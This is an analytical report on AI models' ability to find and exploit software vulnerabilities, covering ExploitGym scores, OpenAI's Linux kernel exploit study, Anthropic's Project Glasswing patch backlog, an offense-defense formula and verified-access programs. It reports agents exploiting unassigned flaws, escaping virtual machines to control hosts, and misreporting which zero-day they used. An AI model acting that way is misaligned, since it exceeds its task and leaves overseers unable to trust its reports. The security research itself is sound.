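In June 2026 OpenAI published scores on both benchmarks for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 85.6 percent on CyberGym, up from 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 39.5 percent on ExploitGym, up from 25.95 percent. The specialized model's success rate rose by about half for exploiting flaws but only about 5 percent for reproducing them, though CyberGym left less room for improvement. It still reproduced flaws about twice as often as it exploited them.

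OpenAI similarly judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It used this to justify giving many people access and warned that the opportunity for defenders might narrow as offensive skill improved.

The Insider lists November ExploitGym scores of 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These scores can't be compared with the June ones because OpenAI evidently changed how it ran or scored ExploitGym in between. GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score of 39.5 percent is higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's November score, although OpenAI had claimed in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber was the better of the two on this test.

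Even so, the November scores suggest that a developer can't prevent a model from learning to exploit flaws just by not training it for security work. Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the previous generation's security model by 10 points. The extra training that turned Astra into GPT-6 Cyber added only 6 points.

Finding a flaw isn't always easier than exploiting one. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent of the vulnerabilities in a test where it couldn't see the source code. It completed 95 percent of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which covers business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL.

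The target also makes a great difference. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test in which security researcher Sean Heelan asked two systems to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The GPT-5.2 system succeeded in every scenario, including those with extra protections. The later GPT-5.4 exploited only 6 percent of the flaws in ExploitGym. Heelan tested only one flaw, so his result can't be generalized, but it shows that a model that looks harmless on one set of targets can look dangerous on another.

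### Agents that switch to another flaw

Agents trying to exploit one vulnerability often find another. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret string 226 times, but 69 of those times it used a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 captures. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. The test uses old versions of software, so the models may have known some of these flaws from training. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the best agents can discover and exploit vulnerabilities independently.

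A model that is good at exploiting flaws is probably also good at finding them, but a model can confirm flaws and still be poor at exploiting them, as Opus 4.6 is. This supports a condition based on exploitation, which would not apply to models that only find flaws and would rarely miss a model that does both well.

A condition that requires the model to discover the flaw itself could miss dangerous exploitation of flaws that other people found. Requiring zero-day exploits, for example, would exclude the ability to exploit published flaws. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which agents identified a published flaw in the Linux kernel of the machine hosting them. They adapted a public exploit, took control of the machine and moved through the connected systems. The patch gap gives attackers plenty of published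 flaws to use in this way.

It is also easier to build safeguards that block exploitation than safeguards that block only exploitation. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's ordinary safety filters for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2 percent of attempts before the agent used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts came close to an exploit. The researchers had no comparable set of harmless requests, such as asking for a missing length check, so the result doesn't show how many the filters would have blocked.

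### OpenAI's Linux kernel study

OpenAI published its Linux study on November 4, 2026, a day before it released GPT-6 Cyber. The study follows one large group of flaws from first suspicion to working exploit, which benchmarks rarely do. Its figures are OpenAI's own claims, made to introduce a product. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that outsiders have verified little of it so far.

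OpenAI's agents first chose the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 2.8 million lines out of more than 40 million. Other agents read this code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A further group tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours.

Exploit-writing agents then used the most promising flaws to attack a standard desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown.

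| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage | Share of all candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 2,308 | – | 100% |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| With a working local exploit | 948 | 55.0% | 41.1% |
| With an exploit and previously unknown | 588 | 62.0% | 25.5% |

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI attributed only 3 percent of the unreproduced findings to mistakes in the model's analysis. The others may be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger, so the share of findings lost at the reproduction stage shouldn't be read as a false-alarm rate.

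The most important figure for a hazard trigger is the 55 percent of this system's confirmed flaws that led to exploits. An attacker could probably use more of the flaws than that, because the agents concentrated on the most promising ones and also built 291 demonstrations that leaked information without giving control. A rule that allowed the system to find kernel flaws but not exploit them would have to rely on safeguards, since the model has both skills.

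The number of unknown flaws depends on when OpenAI counted. By the end of the 10-day project, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and another 299 were under public discussion. These add up to 360, which is exactly 948 minus the 588. Some of these 360 may have been unknown when the agents found them and become public during the 10 days, as other people searched the same code.

OpenAI reported spending $1,213,430 on use of its models, or $1,280 for each of the 948 exploitable flaws and $2,064 for each of the 588 unknown ones. The total excludes the pay of the researchers who reviewed the exploits and patches, but OpenAI called it an upper bound because it expects better tools to lower the cost. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) describes a separate run on a version of Linux that exposes less code to attack. That run produced 21 exploits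 for about $32,936, or $1,568 each, which is only about a fifth more than the $1,280 above.

In June, OpenAI had reported 24 exploits of this type, made with GPT-5.5-Cyber. A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 exploitable flaws at $3,094 each. The October run found 948. It spent more than twice as much in total, which explains some of the increase, but the cost per flaw also fell by 59 percent, even though maintainers had spent three months fixing the kernel. A developer that judged in June that its models were much better at finding kernel flaws than at exploiting them would have had to revise that judgment within months.

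All 948 exploits are local, so an attacker must already control an account on the machine to use them. The agents' reports also needed checking. In an early run, they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check.

GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox are better evidence of discovery, because Mozilla, which makes the browser, judged them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla classified 81 previously unknown flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said the model found these after several generations of other AI models had helped harden Firefox. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a count of working exploits for them. Firefox users benefit from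 the fixes whether or not such exploits exist.

### Fully hardened targets

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against many hardened systems, and the outside tester Irregular was less impressed than OpenAI by Astra on this point. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, evaluated Astra with OpenAI before GPT-6 Cyber came out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, states that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each challenge set a goal, such as running code on a database server, and contained no planted flaws.

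Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none at the "Elite" level. It found and exploited a zero-day in a widely used database system. The flaw would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would normally need another flaw as well. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

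This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser. The experts in OpenAI's test may have guided the model more or had more time, and Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened." An up-to-date Linux desktop with standard protections is hardened in the usual sense, but GPT-6 Cyber defeated those protections hundreds of times from an ordinary account. Irregular didn't test GPT-6 Cyber, the stronger model, so its finding doesn't settle whether that model meets the threshold.

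### Three conditions applied to four systems

A rule could apply when an AI system can find a flaw, when it can both find and exploit one, or only when it can develop working zero-day exploits against many hardened critical systems without human help, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The table compares these conditions with what developers and testers have reported about each system.

| System | Discovery alone | Discovery with exploitation | Exploits against many hardened targets |
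|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | Fires | Probably doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Atlantis, winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Fires | Probably doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | Fires | Probably fires | Probably doesn't fire |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 2026 | Fires | Fires | Fires according to OpenAI; uncertain |

A rule based on discovery alone would treat Big Sleep, which found a crash in SQLite, the same as a system that found hundreds of ways to take over a Linux machine.

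The judgments about Big Sleep and Atlantis under the middle condition are uncertain because both systems were designed to stop at a crash, so their results don't show whether they could have produced an exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much later model than the one Big Sleep used in 2024, exploited only 12 ExploitGym flaws and none with defenses on, so the early Big Sleep was probably weak at exploitation. The same can't be assumed of a tool that runs on a 2026 model. If Google put a stronger model into Big Sleep and still told it to stop at the crash, a rule based on the model's ability could restrict the tool even though a rule based on the tool's behavior would not.

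Whether XBOW's result counts as exploitation depends on the definition of "exploit." Its harmless demonstrations in its own browser would not count if the term covered only harming someone else's system, or only taking control of a machine. GlobalProtect is a serious security product, but success against one such product is far from success against many hardened critical systems. People also reviewed XBOW's reports before it sent them.

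GPT-6 Cyber clearly meets the middle condition. The evidence that it meets the strictest one is good but incomplete. The Linux exploits all target a single system, and people chose that target and reviewed the results. The evidence isn't limited to Linux, though. OpenAI reports that agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. Researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber with other models to develop exploits for a critical flaw in the data compression tool Brotli, which could let an attacker run code remotely in affected programs. These two examples don't show how much GPT-6 Cyber could have done alone.

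The middle condition fits the evidence best, provided it includes a required success rate and a defined target. If one exploit in a laboratory were enough, every model in the ExploitGym table would qualify. If the exploit had to work with standard defenses on, only Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 would have qualified, and Opus 4.6 would have remained available for confirming flaws. That margin is narrow, and a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

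Attackers can also combine models. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* says OpenAI expects that within a few years the best models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a program has, and that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed." An attacker could then find a flaw with a model that no exploitation trigger covers and build the exploit with another. To detect this risk, a developer would have to test whether its model's findings would let a weaker, freely available model finish the attack.

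## Whether attackers or defenders act first on the flaws AI finds

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In 2026, AI models reported flaws in open-source software several times faster than maintainers fixed them, while companies that could change their own code kept up much better. Attackers also used AI to look for flaws, but there is little public evidence so far of successful attacks using the flaws it found.

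### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the following month, reports a total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

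Anthropic itself also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real but rated only 1,094 (62.4 percent) high or critical. Anthropic used the second rate to project that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

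The Hacker News (2026) put the number of confirmed findings in May at 1,726, a count that presumably includes findings with lower ratings. The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic published on November 2.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
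| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without a review, and some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The figures cover only Anthropic's own work on open-source code, so they leave out most of the 129,000 vulnerabilities that the Times Leader editorial attributed to Glasswing.

By November, maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, up from 6 percent in May. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

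In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy then allowed, it had probably missed fixes that maintainers hadn't announced, and maintainers had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because all 1,596 reports sent by May 22 had passed that limit by late August. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for those reports, more than 960 of them would still have had no known fix. The real number could be somewhat lower, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

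Anthropic estimated that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched.

Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic acknowledged that many confirmed flaws were still unreported because it lacked the capacity to report them. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws in the meantime and would not need to write reports on them.

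At first, outsiders could verify very little of this. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that Anthropic had claimed 88 public advisories but listed only 27 fixed vulnerabilities. Anthropic keeps the details of a finding secret until its disclosure period ends, but publishes a digital fingerprint of the finding in advance. Once the details are public, anyone can check whether they match the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious.

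### What the reports did to curl

Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl's development since the 1990s, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations (Stenberg, 2026). For seven years, the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities. AISLE, whose AI system found several of curl's flaws, counts 81 discoveries and more than $90,000 in rewards over that time. Then people began submitting worthless reports written by language models, which the team had to spend time disproving. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, says the payments ended on February 1 and that some worthless reports kept coming after that.

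AI was finding real flaws in curl even during this period. In one week of December 2025, the team received six reports, of which two were clearly worthless and one described a real vulnerability. Two other vulnerabilities were already awaiting publication, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, credits AI tools with finding all three.

The quality of the reports improved sharply in about March 2026, and the number kept rising. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Good reports can take more of a maintainer's time than bad ones, because someone has to fix the flaws they describe. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

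The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that this may have been the project's best decision in a long while, because it let the maintainers rest and return to other work. Customers with support contracts could still reach the team, but no company bought a contract for that reason. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had. Someone who found a serious flaw in early July would have had to wait almost a month to report it, while an attacker who found the same flaw could have used it immediately.

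After the break, the team prepared 22 security fixes for a single release on October 14. It had planned the release for the end of the month but chose the earlier date after receiving a report of a flaw it rated HIGH, the first with that rating in curl since 2023. Even an overloaded team can evidently act quickly on the flaws it considers most dangerous.

In November, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service they had asked to examine their code. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the team's verdicts:

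| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backward, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 percent) identified a real problem, close to the 94 percent of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed as valid by November. But curl's maintainers considered only 11 percent of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the 6,009 confirmed findings probably include many that pose little danger. Maintainers may also be fixing the dangerous flaws at a higher rate than the overall 12 percent.

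The share of findings that are real vulnerabilities may be higher in other projects, because curl is well tested and its team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low in severity. Stenberg said the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Still, by mid-November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year, as many as its bounty program had produced in seven years.

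Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git and dozens of other projects saw the same trend, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another post by Stenberg. He had asked them in an informal online poll, so the result only roughly indicates how widespread the problem is. The Linux maintainers also had to deal with the hundreds of exploitable flaws from OpenAI's October search.

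### Patch the Planet and companies that fix their own code

OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to send maintainers fewer but better reports. The program pays for finding flaws and for much of the work that follows. Engineers from Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding by hand, discard duplicates, correct the severity and write a patch. The maintainers decide whether to use the patch.

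OpenAI says the program covered 19 projects in its first weeks, identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches merged. It gave no exact counts of issues or patches, so nobody can compare its fix rate with Glasswing's. It also acknowledged that its models produced many false positives, which the engineers had to remove before contacting maintainers.

At curl, one engineer produced a list of 22 issues in a week. About a week later, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Expert review appears to spare maintainers much of the checking, but they still have to decide which issues matter.

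The program also left projects with tools they can keep using. For example, in less than a day, the engineers had GPT-5.5-Cyber build a set of fuzzers covering dozens of entry points to one piece of software. Trail of Bits estimated that this would normally take at least several weeks. These tools will find more flaws, so they help only if the project also has people to fix them.

Companies can repair code they own much faster than open-source maintainers can repair theirs. Anthropic reported in May that its models had helped business customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of the launch of its Claude Security tool. That is over 20 times the 97 patches that open-source maintainers had made for Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic sells the tool and didn't say how serious the flaws were, but its explanation for the difference is plausible. A company can order its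 own staff to make a repair, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer, who may first have to deal with a private report from a stranger.

### From a released fix to an installed one

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, but warns that many users may not have installed it. Stenberg gives an example of how hard installing a fix can be. A large American power infrastructure company found an old copy of curl's code library on a Windows computer, which its scanner listed as having several known vulnerabilities. The company asked curl's developers to update the file, but they couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of the library and only whoever built this copy could safely replace it. The company had to work out which program had installed the file and then wait for that program's maker to update it.

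Attackers can act much faster than defenders once a fix is public. Anand built a working exploit for React in 30 minutes, while many organizations take 30 to 60 days to deal with a critical flaw. An attacker who studies new patches can attack those organizations before they install the fix. A browser that updates itself leaves attackers much less time. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so the danger is concentrated in those.

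### How attackers have used AI to find flaws

The clearest public case of attackers using AI to find a flaw is the planned mass attack that Google stopped in May 2026. The criminals had a script that got past two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a browser, though they still needed a valid password. The flaw was an exception that the tool's programmer had written into the login code because of a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. It didn't make the code crash, so a fuzzer would probably have missed it.

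Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains why its analysts believe AI helped both find the flaw and develop the exploit. The script contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. The analysts also argued that language models are good at noticing this type of mistake. They didn't think the criminals had used Google's own model, Gemini.

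The criminals found this flaw first, and the defenders responded before the attack spread. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, but claims only that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with its use.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes government-backed groups that use AI for vulnerability research. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. This gives the group more working attacks to use against people who haven't installed fixes. Other attackers experimented with an add-on that gives a model lessons from over 85,000 real vulnerabilities, so that it reviews code more like an expert.

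Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, as saying that for each zero-day the group can trace to AI there are "probably many more out there." He is probably right that some go unseen, since the style of the criminals' script revealed the use of AI, and a more careful attacker could have removed the comments. But known exploitation of zero-days has risen only modestly, from 8 a month to 11. The increase would probably be larger if attackers were using AI-found flaws on anything like the scale at which defenders are reporting them, unless almost all of the attacks go undetected.

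### How often two people find the same flaw

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that if an attacker and a defender rarely find the same flaws, the defender can fix hundreds without removing any that the attacker has. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarizes his view that an attacker is unlikely to have rediscovered any particular flaw that a defender finds. It adds that the most sophisticated study then available, published by the RAND Corporation in 2017, supported this view but was not conclusive.

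These studies predate the AI tools, and people who use similar models seem to find the same flaws more often. Google's bug bounty program now gets many more duplicate reports, and Wiz and Calif independently found the same PHP flaw. When curl received the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, Stenberg thought others would probably have reported the same problems if the team hadn't enrolled, because so many people now have good models and tools.

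Another hint comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a browser contest where contestants win prizes by demonstrating attacks that use unknown flaws. During a safety test, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. OpenAI reports that the patch led five of the six registered Firefox contestants to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on the browser. Several of the five had probably found the same flaw, or needed it as one step in a longer attack. If criminals had also known about the flaw, the patch would have stopped them from using it too.

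All of these cases involve popular software that many people were searching for flaws at the same time. Defenders are much less likely to find a flaw before an attacker does in an obscure program used by a single hospital. The cases therefore count against Rescorla's view more strongly for browsers and programming languages than for software in general.

### What happens when both sides find more flaws

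Better AI models can help attackers and defenders alike, so it matters whether the two effects cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that they don't. In their model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. Each of the attacker's flaws has a (N − D)/N chance of being one that the defender missed, so for A and D no larger than N:

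flaws only the attacker has = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the software has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find the same number. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

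If an attacker and a defender each find a few flaws at random, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker can exploit those the defender missed. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, few are left that only the attacker could know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half a wall, because an attacker can go around half a wall.

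They thought better tools for finding flaws would work like extra effort on both sides. In the long run, this would favor defenders if they could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers created new ones. The short-run effect was unclear, because extra searching could help attackers, but similar tools would lead both sides to the same flaws.

### Adding the flaws that nobody patches

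Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. The Glasswing figures show how wrong that can be, so the formula needs another term. Let *a* be the share of flaws that the attacker finds, *d* the share that the defender finds, and *p* the share of the defender's findings that users have actually patched. Then:

exposed flaws = N × *a* × (1 − *d* × *p*)

If *p* is 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and that without a strong AI model the attacker finds 20 percent of them and the defender finds 50 percent. With the model, either side finds 90 percent. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves, and the results in the table are rounded.

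| Who has the model | *a* | *d* | Exposed if *p* = 0.6 | Exposed if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14 | 11 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41 | 13 |
| Only the attacker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 63 | 47 |
| Only the defender | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9 | 3 |

If users patch 60 percent of the flaws the defender finds, giving the model to both attacker and defender raises the number of exposed flaws from 14 to 41. A discovery trigger that kept the model from everyone would then protect users. If it kept the model only from defenders, 63 flaws would be exposed, more than the 41 with no restriction.

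Better patching has almost the same effect as a perfect restriction in this example. If both sides have the model and users patch 95 percent of the defender's findings, 13 flaws are exposed, compared with 14 when neither side has the model and users patch 60 percent.

Patching also determines whether the later stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted arrives. When both sides find the same share of flaws, the number of exposed flaws rises until that share reaches 1 ÷ (2*p*) and then falls. If users patch everything, the turning point comes when each side has found half of the flaws. If they patch 60 percent of the findings, it comes when each side has found 83 percent of the flaws, and the number exposed then falls only from about 42 to 40. If they patch half of the findings or fewer, there is no turning point, and any equal improvement in finding flaws helps the attacker. If they patched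 12 percent, the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had fixed by November, about 80 of the 100 flaws would be exposed with the model on both sides.

That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because many of Anthropic's findings are minor and some fixes were still in progress. But the 12 percent refers to released fixes, and fewer will have reached users.

The formula gives the number of exposed flaws but not the chance of a break-in. An attacker who needs only one flaw would be almost as dangerous with 13 as with 41. Having 13 instead of 41 makes more difference when a system's other defenses make most flaws useless, or when the attacker has to combine several.

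### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that which flaws the attacker finds is independent of which ones the defender finds or users patch. Several of the facts above contradict this assumption.

Similar AI models tend to lead both sides to the same flaws, which favors the defender. In the first row of the table, suppose the defender has found all 20 of the attacker's flaws, among others. If users patch 60 percent of those 20, 8 remain exposed, compared with 14 if the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that this overlap favors the defender.

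Published fixes and reports help attackers by revealing what the defender has found. In the same row, if attackers learn of all 50 flaws the defender found, the 20 that users haven't patched are all exposed. Attackers also find 20 percent of the 50 flaws the defender missed, which adds 10. The total is 30, more than twice the original 14. Project Zero's new disclosure deadline could increase this number at first.

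The number of people available to write fixes can matter even more. In the table, users patch the same share of the defender's findings however many there are, but curl's team couldn't fix twice as many flaws just because it received twice as many reports. Suppose the maintainers can fix only 30 flaws. That is 60 percent of the findings when the defender finds 50, but only a third when the defender finds 90. If both sides had the model, 63 flaws would then be exposed, as many as when only the attacker has it. Finding the extra 40 flaws would only give the defender a better choice of which 30 to fix.

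Thirty fixes protect users better when maintainers choose the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, as curl's team did when it hurried out its October release, than when they choose at random. Attackers can choose too, and they will often prefer software whose users are slow to update, where the real value of *p* is well below the average.

The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Defenders have an advantage here if they search each change as it is made, because they see the code before most attackers do. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction, which left attackers very little time to find those three. Running the same model on 20-year-old code in an abandoned library would not protect the library's users in this way, because nobody is there to receive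 the report.

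## Whether access can be limited to verified defenders

Verified access is the main attempt to restrict a model without taking it away from defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs and monitor the users they approve. The checks probably make the strongest models harder for attackers to use, but they also delay or exclude some defenders and have no effect on attackers who run an open-weight model.

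### How the programs grew

OpenAI planned its program before it had a model it considered dangerous. In December 2025 it intended to let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the month it first treated a model as High. In April it gave a more permissive model to a limited set of organizations, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* reported that the program had thousands of verified users by then.

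At first, approved organizations mostly used these models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began letting security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their products, so a vendor's customers could benefit without applying for access themselves.

In August OpenAI split access into two levels under Daybreak, its wider program for defenders. Daybreak Blue members get GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate software that screens everyone else's cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red members can also use models trained for security research, which refuse fewer requests. Selected Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber in November.

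Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing's launch partners in April included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it extended the project to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the size of the possible damage makes sense, but it favors organizations that are already well known. Anthropic might never have heard of the photo library's volunteer, even if their code is in 100 million phones.

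Anthropic said it was holding Mythos Preview back because it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. Its separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. On October 6, 2026, it merged that program with Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing's members moved into the top tier and kept the models they already used without a new review.

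### What an applicant has to show

The merged program has three tiers. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | High-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
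| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The photo library's volunteer would apply for Defense Access. They would need a paid Claude account, a physical passport or other government photo ID, and possibly a phone for a live selfie. They would also have to describe their security work. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It has to declare that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. These rules exist because anyone who steals an approved user's key also gets the reduced safeguards.

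Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A company's own testing team can submit a recognized security certificate or point to a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, along with evidence of its testers' skills. A testing firm can qualify by showing recent credit for a published vulnerability. Applicants also declare that they check employees' backgrounds and control the devices those employees use. Anthropic takes the applicant's word for some of this, so its review is better at establishing who is responsible for an account than how well they protect it.

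Most approved users must let Anthropic keep records of their requests to check for misuse. Anthropic exempts organizations that already had an exemption for its strongest models, and plans to let eligible companies keep the data in storage they control. It prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier, and can withdraw access whenever it sees a violation of its policies.

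OpenAI uses a similar mix of identity checks, legal declarations, limits on approved uses and monitoring. Since September it has required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key. Unlike Anthropic, it accepts individuals for its more permissive level, which matters to researchers who work alone. For GPT-6 Cyber it added checks on whether the model's behavior matches the user's permissions, according to International Business Times Australia, and by default it accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

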